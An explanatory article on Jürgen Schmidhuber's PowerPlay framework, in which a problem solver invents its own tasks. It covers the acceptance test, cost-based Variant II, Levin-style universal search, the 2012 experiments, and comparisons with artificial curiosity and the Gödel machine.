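# PowerPlay: Schmidhuber's framework for a problem solver that invents its own tasks

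## What PowerPlay is and when it accepts a new task

PowerPlay is an algorithmic framework for training a general problem solver on tasks that the system invents. It repeatedly finds a task that the current solver cannot do, together with a modified solver that can do that task and every task learned before. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the framework in *POWERPLAY* (2011), a technical report dated 22 December 2011 from the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA in Lugano. He revised the report in November 2012, and *Frontiers in Psychology* published a journal version, Schmidhuber's *PowerPlay* (2013), on 7 June 2013. The definitions and algorithms are the same in the report and the journal version.

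Most of computer science looks for solutions to given problems. PowerPlay also uses a search procedure to choose the next problem for a learning machine, rather than leaving that choice to a human teacher. Schmidhuber (2012) argues in *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks*, a companion report on the kind of network he meant to use as the solver, that teachers generally do not know which tasks the learner cannot yet solve but could easily learn from its current state. A trained solver usually generalises, meaning it succeeds on many tasks it was not trained on, so a teacher cannot infer its limits from the list of past lessons.

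Schmidhuber took the idea from the way infants play. Babies move their eyes and fingers to find out what happens, even when they aren't hungry and nobody rewards them. He says they prefer new tasks that are easy to learn over ones that are hard or impossible, and get bored with a task once they know its solution. The skills they learn may later help them solve external problems, such as finding food. This analogy motivates the design but isn't evidence that it works. Schmidhuber calls the idea that skills will transfer to external problems a "biologically inspired hope", and he grants that one can construct external tasks for which the self-invented ones don't help or even slow the search.

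### The loop and the acceptance test

The solver is the program that PowerPlay improves. It can be any program for an ordinary computer, or something narrower such as the connection weights of a neural network with fixed wiring. The user supplies a first version, s_0, and s_i denotes the version after the i-th accepted task. A task consists of a problem identifier, which the solver reads as input, and a computable procedure that decides whether the solver has succeeded. The accepted tasks T_1, ..., T_i make up the repertoire.

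The search does not edit the solver directly. It tries out candidate programs, and each candidate program p has a limited amount of running time for three jobs, which it may do in any order:

- Task invention: p computes a task T.
- Solver modification: p computes a modified version q of the present solver s_{i−1}. It may read and run the present solver's code, and often a change of a few bits is enough.
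- Validation: p tries to show that the pair of T and q is acceptable. Schmidhuber's own term for this is "correctness demonstration".

If p runs out of time or the validation fails, the search goes on to another candidate program and the solver stays unchanged. If the validation succeeds, T enters the repertoire as T_i, q becomes s_i, and the loop starts again from the new solver. Schmidhuber calls this version of the framework Variant I.

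A pair passes the acceptance test when three conditions hold:

1. s_{i−1} does not solve T: the old solver fails the new task.
2. q solves T: the new solver succeeds on it.
3. q solves T_k for every k < i: the new solver still does all earlier tasks.

A task counts as new if the old solver fails at it. PowerPlay accepts the task only together with a new solver that can already solve it, which excludes tasks that are impossible or too hard for the time available. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a paper on open-ended AI, says this "explicit criterion for novelty and validity" distinguishes PowerPlay from other systems that generate their own challenges.

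The test doesn't check whether a task is useful, interesting or hard. The loop accepts the first pair that passes, so what the system learns depends on the order in which the search tries candidate programs. Schmidhuber writes that the new solver "provably" does its tasks, but a formal proof isn't required. A candidate program may search for one from axioms that describe the solver, or it may just run the old and new solvers on the tasks and check the results.

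### Two formats for a task

In pattern recognition, a task is a quadruple (I, O, t, n). The solver s must read the input I, compute the output O and halt within t time steps, and its length L(s) must be less than n bits. The input can have two parts, the address of an image in a database and a query about that image, so the same image can be used in many tasks. In Schmidhuber's illustration, one query might come to mean "does this image contain at least one black pixel?" and another "does it show a cow?".

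Tasks that involve acting in an environment have the format (I, J, t, n). The solver reads I and then has t steps to receive inputs and take actions. J is a small program that determines whether the solver succeeded by examining the record of the whole episode, rather than by comparing an output with a fixed answer. For a robot arm, J might check that the last observation shows the arm at its target and that no negative reward, the signal for a collision, occurred on the way.

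The time limit t makes it possible to check whether the old solver fails by running it for t steps, provided the environment can be restarted. Without a limit, failure could be impossible to establish, because no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever produce an answer.

Because of the time and size limits, solving an old problem more efficiently can also count as a new task. Suppose the repertoire contains T_k = (I, J, t_k, n) and the present solver needs nearly all of the t_k steps. The task (I, J, t_i, n), with t_i well below t_k, poses the same problem with a shorter time limit. The present solver fails this task, so it is admissible on the same terms as a wholly new problem. Lowering n similarly creates the task of solving the problem with a smaller solver. Schmidhuber suggests requiring a minimum gain ε, since otherwise the system could spend its time on a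 long series of tiny improvements.

The number n limits the length of the whole solver, not just the part that handles the task, and later solvers must still meet the limits of all earlier tasks. A single accepted task with a tight n therefore caps the size of every later solver.

A toy example with made-up step counts illustrates the test. The solver reads a short bit pattern and a one-bit query, then has to print a target. The size limit is large enough to ignore. The initial solver s_0 prints 0 whatever it reads.

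| Proposed task | Old solver | Modified solver | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 100, query 0, target 100, 10 steps | Prints 0 and fails | Copies the pattern in 4 steps | Accepted as T_1 |
| Pattern 0111, query 0, target 0111, 10 steps | Copies the pattern in 5 steps and succeeds | Irrelevant | Rejected |
| Pattern 100, query 1, target 001, 20 steps | Prints 100 and fails | Copies on query 0; reverses on query 1, in 12 steps | Accepted as T_2 |
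| Pattern 100, query 1, target 001, 8 steps | Needs 12 steps and fails | Reverses in 7 steps | Accepted as T_3 |

The search rejects the pattern 0111, even though it never occurred in an earlier task, because the copying routine learned for T_1 already generalises to it. When the query 1 first appears, a cruder modification would make the solver reverse every pattern. It would then solve the new task, which the old solver cannot, but it would also print 001 in answer to T_1, so the pair of task and modified solver would not pass. T_3 is the same problem as T_2 with less time allowed.

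### What the guarantee against forgetting covers

Neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. Schmidhuber says that PowerPlay cannot forget, by design. For Variant I, this follows from the acceptance test, but only for accepted tasks. In the toy case, the solver could copy 0111, but the search rejected that task as too easy, so it is not in the repertoire. A later modification could replace the general copying routine with one that handles only the pattern 100, and the test would not detect the loss. Skills that the solver has through generalisation are unprotected until an accepted task covers them. If the solver loses one, the corresponding task becomes new again and can enter the repertoire like any other.

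The strength of the guarantee for an accepted task depends on the environment. In a deterministic environment, such as a simulated robot whose state the system can reset, the system can validate the new solver by running it on an old task again and checking whether it still reaches the goal. Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012) used such an environment in *First Experiments with POWERPLAY*. Their network moved a small viewing window over a still photograph until it halted, and a task's goal was the network's internal state at that point. After each change, the network had to reproduce the saved internal states for all earlier tasks.

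This is not possible in the real world, which changes in unknown ways and which the solver sees only in part. Schmidhuber's remedy is to keep a trace of each solved task: the input, the reward, the solver's internal state and its action at every time step. To check an old skill, validation feeds the recorded inputs to the new solver and compares its actions with the recorded ones. It has to compare actions rather than check whether the goal is reached, because the trace contains the world's responses only to the old solver's actions. If the new solver acts differently, what would have happened next is unknown. Replay also often uses fewer resources than a test in the environment.

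A successful replay shows that the same inputs still produce the same actions, but not that those actions would reach the goal today. If someone has moved the robot arm's target since the recording, a solver can pass the replay and miss the target. Schmidhuber accepts this and counts the same goal in a changed environment as a different task, even when only noise on the inputs has changed. The reason, according to Srivastava and colleagues, is that the system cannot, in general, know what is noise and what is not. They expect it to eventually find a compact solver that copes with all the noisy versions it has seen, but PowerPlay does not guarantee this.

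The replay can also be too strict, because a new solver that has found a quicker way to the same goal would fail it for acting differently. Schmidhuber notes this problem but keeps the rule, since a single faster run in the real world could be luck. He also sketches looser, probabilistic versions. One assumes that a fixed number of repeated trials is enough to estimate how well a solver does. Another accepts a new task if the probability of forgetting any old solution stays below a threshold. Both give up certainty to gain evidence about the current world.

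In *One Big Net For Everything* (2018), Schmidhuber uses traces as training data rather than as a test for accepting new tasks. He proposes retraining a single network, by ordinary gradient-based methods, on traces of a newly learned skill and of those old skills "still considered worth memorizing". The system may deliberately drop other old skills.

### Variant II: accepting a pair by its total cost

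Variant I rejects a pair if the new solver fails to solve even one old task within its old limits, however much it gains elsewhere. Schmidhuber considers several ways of relaxing this. A mild one lets some old solutions slow down as long as the sum of the running times does not increase. (The technical report mistakenly says "does not decrease," which the journal version corrects.) Variant II goes further and replaces the three conditions with a single comparison of costs.

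In Variant II a task is just a pair (I, J), and all tasks share one time limit, t_max. Let t'(T) be the time that solver s needs for task T, or t_max if it fails. Let r(T) be a reward for solving T. Schmidhuber allows many cost functions and gives this one as an example:

Cost(s) = L(s) + α Σ [t'(T) − r(T)]

The sum runs over all tasks in the repertoire plus the proposed one. L(s) is again the length of the solver, and the positive number α sets the weight of a time step relative to a bit of length. The search accepts a pair when the old solver's cost minus the new solver's cost is greater than a threshold ε. Both costs cover the same tasks, so the old solver's cost reflects its failure on the new one. The reward for a new self-made task should exceed t_max, so that any task the solver can do lowers the total.

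In this example, α = 1, t_max = 100, and the repertoire contains one task, with one more proposed. It is implicit in the formula that a solver earns the reward only for tasks it solves, so the example assumes a reward of 120 for a solved task and 0 for an unsolved one. If both solvers received the same rewards whether or not they solved the tasks, the rewards would cancel out of the comparison. The old solver has length 500, solves the old task in 10 steps and fails the new one. The new solver has length 505 and solves the old task in 14 steps and the new one in 30.

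Old solver: 500 + (10 − 120) + (100 − 0) = 490

New solver: 505 + (14 − 120) + (30 − 120) = 309

The saving is 181, so Variant II accepts the pair for any ε below 181, even though the solver has grown and the old task now takes four steps longer. Variant I would have rejected the same pair if the old task had come with a limit of, say, 12 steps.

The solver can also forget a task entirely. Suppose α, the time limit and the rewards are unchanged. The old solver has length 500 and needs 90 steps for the old task, while the new solver has the same length, fails the old task and does the new one in 30 steps. The costs are 500 + (90 − 120) + 100 = 570 for the old solver and 500 + 100 + (30 − 120) = 510 for the new one. With ε below 60, the search accepts the pair, and the system loses a slow skill and gains a fast one, so it can do only as many tasks as before. Variant II therefore guarantees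 a lower total cost at each step, not a growing list of abilities, although the forgotten task stays in the sum and relearning it would still lower the cost considerably.

A user can influence these trades by setting the rewards for external tasks, which come from outside the system. The higher the reward, the less likely the solver is to give up the skill. Schmidhuber also suggests that the system could track which old tasks depend on each component of the solver and give up valuable components less readily. Srivastava and colleagues present Variant II as the framework for their experiments, but their program follows the stricter rule and adds a new task only if the changed network still solves every earlier one.

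## How the search finds the simplest task, and what the 2012 experiments showed

At any moment, many pairs of task and modified solver would pass the acceptance test, and PowerPlay takes the first one that its search finds and validates. The subtitle of the 2011 report calls the task in that pair "the simplest still unsolvable problem". Schmidhuber uses "simplest" to mean fastest to find, counting the time a candidate program takes to invent the task, modify the solver and validate the pair.

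A task's simplicity depends on both the length of its description and the time needed to solve and validate it. "Print the ten-millionth binary digit of π" is a short description, but the solver needs a long computation to carry it out, and validating the solver takes just as long. Copying a particular string of 30 bits takes longer to specify, because the description has to contain the bits, but hardly any time to run. To rank these two tasks, the search needs a rule for weighing length against time. Simplicity also depends on the solver rather than on what people find easy. Reversing a string of 40 bits is tedious for people but trivial for a solver that starts out with bit operations, while recognising a cow is easy for people and hard for that solver. The ranking changes with every accepted pair, because candidate programs can use the current solver's code.

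### How universal search divides its time

The exchange rate comes from universal search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973 for problems whose solutions are quick to check. It runs all programs in parallel and gives each a share of the time equal to its prior probability P(p), a measure of how promising the program looks before any test. Schmidhuber (2004), in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, extended the method from single problems to sequences of problems. One of the implementations he proposes for PowerPlay builds on this extension, known as OOPS. It sets a time limit t_lim and works in rounds:

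1. Double t_lim and collect every program p for which P(p)·t_lim is at least 1, so that p gets at least one step.
2. Run each of these programs for at most P(p)·t_lim steps. Within that time it must complete all three of its jobs.
3. If a program fails, undo its changes to working memory, which costs no more than running it did.
4. Stop at the first program that succeeds. If none does, start the next round.

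The simplest prior is P(p) = 2^−L(p), where L(p) is the length of program p in bits. Suppose only two programs lead to an acceptable pair. One is 10 bits long and needs 50 steps, and the other is 12 bits long and needs 5.

| t_lim | Steps for the 10-bit program | Steps for the 12-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 16, too few | 4, too few |
| 32,768 | 32, too few | 8, succeeds |
| 65,536 | 64, would succeed | Search already over |

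The search finds the longer program first because it is so much faster. One extra bit of length delays a program as much as doubling its running time, so the search in effect ranks programs by L(p) + log₂ t(p), where t(p) is the number of steps. The sum is about 15.6 for the 10-bit program and 14.3 for the 12-bit one. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, calls the smallest such sum for a given solution its Kt complexity. The ranking is only approximate because the algorithm does not fix the order of programs within a round.

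The same scheme bounds the total search time. Suppose a program p needs f(k) steps to solve a problem of size k and check the result. It gets enough time in the first round where t_lim reaches f(k)/P(p). Since t_lim doubles each round, it is less than 2f(k)/P(p) in that round. If the programs are self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another, their probabilities add up to at most 1, so a round takes at most t_lim steps. All earlier rounds together take fewer steps than the final round's t_lim. The search therefore ends within 4f(k)/P(p) steps, apart from overhead, or O(f(k)/P(p)).

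For a fixed program, 1/P(p) does not depend on k, so theorists treat it as a constant and call the method asymptotically optimal. Levin notes that this notion of optimality ignores constant factors "completely", and Schmidhuber quotes Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite". The constant can be enormous. With the prior above, it is 2^40, about a trillion, for a 40-bit program. If that program needs a million steps, a computer performing a billion steps per second could take about 35 years to reach it, and each further bit doubles that time.

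PowerPlay has an advantage over a search for the solution to a given problem because it can choose a problem for which f(k)/P(p) is small. Schmidhuber argues that this freedom may greatly shorten the wait between improvements, even though searching for task-solver pairs seems harder than searching for solvers alone, because a fairly simple task with an easy solution is often available. The bound does not cover how long the search would take to reach a particular task that somebody cares about.

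The constant can also shrink as the system learns. The OOPS version keeps every accepted task and solver, along with the program that found them, in read-only storage. Later candidate programs can copy, edit and run this material. If a program that takes 40 bits from scratch takes only 25 when it can call stored code, and runs no slower, the search reaches it about 33,000 (2^15) times sooner. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) gives the general rule that describing a solution in Δ fewer bits speeds up its discovery by a factor of 2^Δ. The saving is limited because knowledge of a problem's structure replaces search "at most bit for bit", according to *The program is still there* (2026).

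OOPS has achieved such savings on tasks that a person chose. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* reports that the system could not solve instances with more than three disks within a week. Schmidhuber then taught it an easier task first, writing k ones followed by k twos, and within a few more days it found a program that solved every instance up to 30 disks. It had reused its earlier solution to raise the probability of useful instructions, which made the search about 1,000 times faster. In PowerPlay, the same benefit depends on whether solving self-invented tasks produces code that is useful for later ones. Useful code also becomes harder to find as the store grows.

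Schmidhuber also outlines a version of PowerPlay that replaces OOPS with an evolutionary algorithm, which proposes both the task and the change to a neural network. This version may be simpler to build but is less general.

### Four ways to validate a pair

Marcus Hutter points out in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that universal search is only effective where a fast check is available. PowerPlay's check covers the whole repertoire, which keeps growing. Schmidhuber expects validation to be perhaps the most time-consuming of a candidate program's three jobs, and he describes four ways to do it.

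The simplest way to check that a new solver still solves the old tasks is to run it on all of them. With 300 tasks of 10 steps each, this takes 3,000 steps, and the number grows with every task added to the repertoire.

A proof could make these runs unnecessary. The user supplies axioms that describe how each instruction changes the solver's state, and the candidate program generates proofs until it proves that the new solver can do all the tasks and the old one cannot. Schmidhuber calls this the most general method. However, the time spent searching for a proof counts against the pair like any other time.

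A more modest method is to track dependencies. The system divides the solver into components, such as the weights of a network, and lists the tasks whose current solutions use each component. After a change, it needs to re-test only the tasks listed for the changed components, because the change can't affect a computation that doesn't use them. It updates the lists after accepting a pair. In an ordinary dense network, nearly every weight contributes to every answer, so each list would contain nearly every task and tracking would save almost no testing.

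The system can also freeze all old code and let candidate programs only add to it. In a simple version, each new task starts its own piece of code, so the old tasks remain solvable and need no check. But each task then has its own entry point, and a new task can never be solved by old code alone. OOPS avoids this by spending half its time running the most recent successful program on the new task, adding instructions only when execution reaches the end of the existing code. The old tasks finish before they reach the added instructions, so the system need not test them again. OOPS spends the other half on fresh programs, which it must test on all tasks, old and new. Because frozen code can't be changed, the solver can only grow, and the system can't solve tasks that require a smaller solver.

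### Why small changes win

With tracking, the search favours changes that affect few old tasks. For example, suppose two candidate programs of equal length each need 100 steps to invent a task, modify the solver and test the new skill, and the repertoire again holds 300 tasks of 10 steps each. The first program changes a component that all 300 tasks use, so it needs 3,100 steps in total. The second changes a component that only five tasks use, so it needs 150. Under the prior 2^−L(p), the search would still find the second program first if its code were three bits longer.

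Schmidhuber expects this pressure to divide the solver into fairly independent regions without anyone designing it that way. Running time favors small changes only if they take fewer steps to check. When the system re-tests everything, checking takes the same 3,000 steps for every successful candidate. Small changes may still be favored in that case, because a change that affects less of the solver is less likely to break an old skill and so passes more often.

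### Experiment 1: labelling points in a square

Srivastava and colleagues tried the framework out in two small systems. Both replace full OOPS with a Levin-style enumeration, which for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives every program of at most m bits 2^(m − length) steps. Candidate programs cannot call stored code from earlier searches, so the system can reuse only what is in the solver itself.

In the first experiment, the solver is a feedforward network that takes the coordinates of a point in the unit square and outputs the label 0 or 1. A candidate program that starts with the bit 1 encodes a point, and the target is the label that the network does not currently give it. The program then trains the network by gradient descent on all points so far, including the new one, and checks whether the network labels them all correctly. Processing one point takes one step, so each pass over the training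 set takes more steps as the repertoire grows.

The single bit 0 encodes a compression task, which is to shrink the network's weights while keeping all the labels right. Because this program is so short, it gets roughly half of the search time, by the authors' estimate.

After each accepted task, Srivastava and colleagues plotted the network's labels on a dense grid. The boundary between the two labels could have any shape at the start, but compression soon favoured a straight line. After a few tasks the boundary began to bend, and it became more irregular with more points. They describe the change as a new developmental stage.

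Plane geometry explains much of this. A straight line can produce any labelling of three points that are not in a row, but it cannot produce every labelling of four points. As labelled points accumulate, there are fewer places where the network could reverse its answer and keep the boundary straight. Eventually the search finds a bend more easily than another adjustment of the line.

The labels reflect only the network's own errors, which count as errors only because the system defines them that way. No rule connects the points labelled 1, and a network with different initial weights would have received different labels, so there is no test set on which the solver could improve. The experiment shows that the loop runs, that it keeps finding points to relabel, and that the network can store a growing list of arbitrary exceptions. The 2011 report also describes a variant in which a teacher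 supplies the correct label for each point the system proposes. This would tie the tasks to a fact outside the network, but the report gives no results for it.

### Experiment 2: moving a fovea over a photograph

The second experiment uses a self-delimiting neural network, or SLIM network, which Schmidhuber considered well suited to PowerPlay. A self-delimiting program determines its own length as it runs. In the network, the program consists of the weights of the connections that carry a signal during a run, and the run ends when a halt neuron becomes active enough. Most of the other neurons compete in small groups, and only the winner in each group passes on a signal, so parts of the network can stay idle during a task. Tracking is possible because the system records which connections a run has used.

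Srivastava and colleagues used a network with 20 groups of four neurons and 1,120 connections. It moved a simulated fovea, a square window 81 pixels wide, over a photograph of the city of Lugano. The network received 25 brightness averages from the window, taken over small areas in the centre and larger areas at the edges. Eight outputs determined the direction and size of each movement.

A candidate program here encodes a set of numbers that identifies the task and serves as a constant input to the network. The system first spends part of the time budget checking whether the present network halts on this input. If it does, the task is not new. Otherwise, the system changes a few weights at random until a version of the network halts on the input and still solves every earlier task. A task's goal is an internal state represented by three neurons. The values of these neurons when the altered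 network first halts on the new input become the new task's goal.

The system fixes the goal only after the network has reached it. In this experiment, a "new skill" means that the network now halts on an input where it previously exceeded the time limit. The published algorithm does not require the final state or the fovea's path to differ from those of earlier tasks.

In one eight-hour run on a standard PC, the network learned 340 tasks. Of these, 67 were new skills, with action sequences of up to 27 steps. The other 273 were compressions, which reduced either the size of the weights or the total number of connection uses without increasing the other. Over the run, the earlier skills came to need fewer connection uses, as the compression tasks required, and fewer steps with an active output neuron. Srivastava and colleagues interpreted the second trend as a sign that the network was building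 internal representations of its interactions with the environment. It could equally be a side effect of compression, since a network that uses fewer connections will often activate its outputs less.

The clearest result is that successful attempts changed few weights. For each attempt, the system randomly chose how many weights to modify, from 1 to 15. If all numbers were equally likely, the average attempt changed eight weights, but the successful ones changed 2.9 on average. This bias toward small changes appeared once the repertoire had reached a significant size. A typical task used about 600 of the 1,120 connections, so the network learned each new skill while leaving nearly all of the weights involved unchanged.

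Srivastava and colleagues attribute the small changes to faster validation, since changing fewer weights means re-testing fewer tasks. But the same pattern would appear if large changes more often broke an old skill. Separating the two explanations would take a comparison run in which every candidate is re-tested on all earlier tasks, however few weights it changes, and they report no such run.

The evidence that the network divides itself into modules is weaker. After 227 tasks, 50 of them new skills, all the skills shared 110 connections, most of which lead out of the input neurons. The remaining connections served only some skills, and the overlap between skills decreased in places. But if a typical task uses 600 of the 1,120 connections, about nine tasks in ten would use at least one of any three connections picked at random. Accepted changes could affect far fewer earlier tasks, and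 the authors say they tend to affect few, but their plots count changed weights instead of affected tasks. The plots also omit the search time per new skill, which would show directly whether the search slows down as the repertoire grows.

All the detailed figures come from that single run, although Srivastava and colleagues describe the results as "consistent over many different runs". They report no controls for either experiment, such as a network that learns randomly chosen tasks or one that never compresses. Neither system was tested on an external task, so the experiments cannot show whether self-invented tasks prepare a solver for anything else. The 2011 report had also announced work with a more demanding environment, a physically realistic simulation of the iCub humanoid robot, but Schmidhuber's summary of experiments in the 2013 journal version does not mention the robot.

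## How PowerPlay differs from artificial curiosity and from the Gödel machine

Before PowerPlay, Schmidhuber had worked for two decades on artificial curiosity, which rewards an agent for learning about its environment. In 2003 he also proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved the rewrite useful. PowerPlay looks for what is new but learnable, as artificial curiosity does, and must validate a change before adopting it, as the Gödel machine does. Unlike both, it measures progress by the tasks that a solver can do.

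### From prediction error to compression progress

The first curious agent, from 1990, consisted of two neural networks. A controller chose the agent's actions, and a world model learned to predict what the agent would observe after each one. *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019) describes the two as adversaries because the model learned to reduce its prediction errors, while the controller received those errors as its reward. The controller therefore sought situations that the model could not yet predict, and lost its reward for them once the model had learned them.

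The scheme suits many deterministic environments but fails where the errors never go away, the usual example being a television screen showing white noise. In the made-up figures below, a model predicts 100 bits per visit on each of two screens, one showing coin flips and the other a repeating pattern. The last two columns show how much the errors fell since the previous visit.

| Visit | Errors on coin flips | Errors on pattern | Fall on coin flips | Fall on pattern |
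|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | – | – |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for its model's errors gets more reward from watching the coin flips than the pattern from the second visit on, when the model has begun to learn the pattern. If the agent is rewarded for reductions in error instead, it gets reward from watching the pattern until the model has learned it, and then gets none from either screen. Schmidhuber switched to rewarding reductions in error in 1991. One implementation added a network that learned to predict how much the model was about to change. Noise pushes the model in all directions, but the changes largely cancel out, so the expected change and the reward stay small.

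A 1995 version measured learning as information gain, the difference between the model's probabilities before and after an observation. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, points out that such statistical models can miss regularities. The digits of π, for example, look random to a model that sees only a limited window of earlier digits, although a short program computes them all.

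The system he developed between 1997 and 2002 therefore used programs as experiments. Two modules, called the left brain and the right brain, jointly proposed a program and a yes-or-no question about its outcome. If they predicted different answers, they could agree to run the program, and the winner received a reward from the loser. Neither module could keep earning rewards from outcomes that both predicted correctly or that neither could predict. A small penalty for each computing step favoured simple experiments. This is the earlier system most similar to PowerPlay, because it invents computational problems and favours those that need little computation.

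The general theory replaces prediction error with compression. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) proposes that an agent store its entire history of actions and observations, keep trying to compress it, and receive a reward proportional to the number of bits saved. The old and new compressors must be compared on the same history, and the stricter version of the measure also includes the compressor's length.

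Suppose the history contains 1,000 bits of coin flips and 1,000 bits of a repeating pattern. A 100-bit compressor that stores the history unchanged needs 2,100 bits, including its own code. Replacing it with a 150-bit compressor that regenerates the pattern reduces the total to 1,150 bits, so the agent earns a reward of 950. The agent would earn nothing for a compressor that copied the coin flips into its code, because the
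code would grow by as many bits as it saved. An agent in a dark room also stops earning reward, because its observations soon become fully predictable and it has nothing more to compress.

### A yes-or-no test instead of a reward

PowerPlay's acceptance test excludes the dark room and the noisy screen in a different way. The old solver can already predict darkness, so that task isn't new. Predicting the noise can pass validation only by luck, because no modified solver can do it reliably.

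PowerPlay can, however, learn recorded noise. If the task is to reproduce a particular sequence of 1,000 coin flips, a solver can pass the test by storing the bits, provided the size limit leaves room. The search will reach such a task late because its description is long, but Variant I does not rule it out. The point-labelling network in the 2012 experiments learned arbitrary facts of this kind, one label at a time. Compression progress gives no reward for learning them, whereas PowerPlay counts each one as a new skill.

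Schmidhuber lists three drawbacks of PowerPlay compared with an ideal curious agent. The most serious is that PowerPlay is greedy. It takes whatever task it can find and validate first, so many easy tasks may keep it from a hard but valuable one, "at least temporarily". An agent that maximises its future learning progress can instead accept a long stretch without reward to reach something that will teach it a lot. A year earlier, Schmidhuber had made a similar criticism of a curiosity method by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues, which looked only one step ahead and so let a small immediate reward outweigh many large later ones.

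He replies that easy tasks should soon run out, because the solver has limited capacity and each skill it learns generalises to many tasks it has never tried. Generalisation does remove some easy tasks, since a solver with a general copying routine has no more copying tasks to learn, except faster or smaller versions. It is less clear that limited capacity helps, because a solver full of easy tasks has little room for a hard one and must compress its old skills first. Schmidhuber also expects it to become harder and harder to find new tasks that the solver can learn without forgetting old ones, and he says that experiments are needed to analyse this.

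Another drawback is that PowerPlay may discard most of its history and keep only the tasks it has solved, while the ideal curious agent tries to improve its performance on its whole history, including everything it has not yet understood. Schmidhuber answers that a PowerPlay system could store the history too and could always set itself the task of compressing it better. That would bring the two approaches much closer together, but it is an addition to the framework. PowerPlay's ordinary compression tasks shrink or speed up the solver rather than find a shorter description of what the agent has observed.

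He also concedes that a yes-or-no test carries less information than a graded reward. Variant I treats a skill that makes a hundred others easier the same as an isolated trick. He points to Variant II, which measures savings in cost, as the remedy. This is only a partial remedy, because Variant II accepts the first pair whose saving exceeds the threshold ε and does not replace it if a larger saving is found later.

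Schmidhuber objects that earlier curious agents relied on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Standard methods may fail when the agent sees only part of its environment or when rewards change over time. Curiosity rewards change by design, because the reward for learning something vanishes once the agent has learned it. Theoretically optimal versions of these agents avoid this problem but are impractical to run, while PowerPlay's Variant I doesn't use such a reward.

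PowerPlay also guarantees that the solver keeps its accepted skills, which the betting game did not. The difference from the general theory is smaller, because a compressor that forgot a regularity would need more bits to store the history, and a full evaluation would detect this. But the practical systems evaluated compressors on only part of the history to save time, so they could miss such a loss. *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* says only that PowerPlay "presumably" handles forgetting better than the betting game, and reports no comparison.

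The evidence of usefulness is stronger for the older systems than for PowerPlay. Schmidhuber reports that several of the curious agents built between 1991 and 2002 collected external reward faster with curiosity than without it, although he adds that one can always design an environment where curiosity does harm. PowerPlay has no comparable result because the 2012 experiments included no external task.

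### PowerPlay under a 2026 definition of curiosity

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a position paper with Schmidhuber among its authors, argue that today's language-model agents do not explore curiously. When such an agent tries many options, it draws varied outputs from a fixed model and does not improve its predictions of the environment. They propose to reserve the word "curious" for systems that meet four commitments, with a fifth for open-ended settings:

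1. The agent predicts how the environment will respond to its actions.
2. The predictions improve during an episode because of what the agent observes.
3. The agent chooses actions where it expects its predictions to improve.
4. The improvement persists after the observations have left the agent's immediate context.
5. The agent chooses for itself what to investigate.

Amayuelas and colleagues credit PowerPlay with extending curiosity to agents that must generate their own questions "in pursuit of compression progress". They do not check PowerPlay against the list of commitments, and Variant I meets less of the list than their remark suggests. It clearly meets the fifth commitment if the user does not supply the tasks. It also keeps what it learns, but the fourth commitment is about predictions, and Variant I keeps the ability to carry out tasks.

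The first three commitments require a model that predicts the environment, but Variant I can work without one. For example, a solver can move a robot arm to its target without forecasting anything. The trace records how the environment responded, but validation uses it only to check that the new solver still produces the same actions. The search keeps the first pair that passes validation, regardless of how much the solver is expected to learn from the task.

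Voyager is a language-model agent that accumulates a library of executable skills. Amayuelas and colleagues do not count it as curious because no part of it scores predictions about the environment, so no expected improvement in those predictions can guide its actions. Their reasoning closely fits PowerPlay's Variant I, which also builds up a store of skills without scoring predictions. By these criteria, Variant I invents its own questions but is not a curious agent.

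A user could close part of the gap by restricting the tasks to predictions, such as naming the next observation after a given action. Each accepted pair would then improve the solver's predictions, although the choice of task would still depend on how quickly the search finds it. Existing systems tend to have the opposite gap. According to the paper, WorldLLM, which revises written hypotheses about its environment as it acts, meets the first four commitments but not the fifth, because people define the space of hypotheses. Amayuelas and colleagues consider meeting all five at once an unsolved problem.

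### What a Gödel machine must prove

In his 2010 theory, Schmidhuber also describes how to pursue curiosity optimally by giving a Gödel machine the expected sum of future curiosity rewards as its goal. PowerPlay gives up this optimality so that it can run on existing computers.

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, its environment and its goal. As Schmidhuber explains in *Gödel Machines*, the goal is a utility function that the user can choose freely, provided it can be formalised. A typical one is the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life:

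u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env the state of the environment, r(t) the reward at time t, and T the final time step, which the machine may have to estimate. The proof searcher looks for a program that rewrites the machine's code, together with a proof that running this program now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Once the searcher finds both, the machine runs the program.

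If the Gödel machine leaves its code as it is, it can keep searching for other rewrites. Suppose an available rewrite has an expected reward of 110, compared with 100 if the machine never changed its code. If continued search would lead to a different rewrite with an expected total of 120, the theorem is false for the first rewrite and the machine doesn't carry it out. This is why Schmidhuber says the Gödel machine isn't greedy. PowerPlay doesn't compare a change with later opportunities.

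The two systems can therefore make different decisions about the same change. PowerPlay accepts a modification that adds a new skill even if the skill will never earn any reward, whereas a Gödel machine has no reason to. A Gödel machine may also accept removing a useless old skill to speed up everything else, which PowerPlay's Variant I rejects if the skill is in the repertoire. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) also distinguishes proving that a change raises utility from proving that an agent can decide a task outside the class available to it with its given resources. PowerPlay doesn't establish that second claim either, because its tasks are new to the present solver but can be done by some solver within the system's means.

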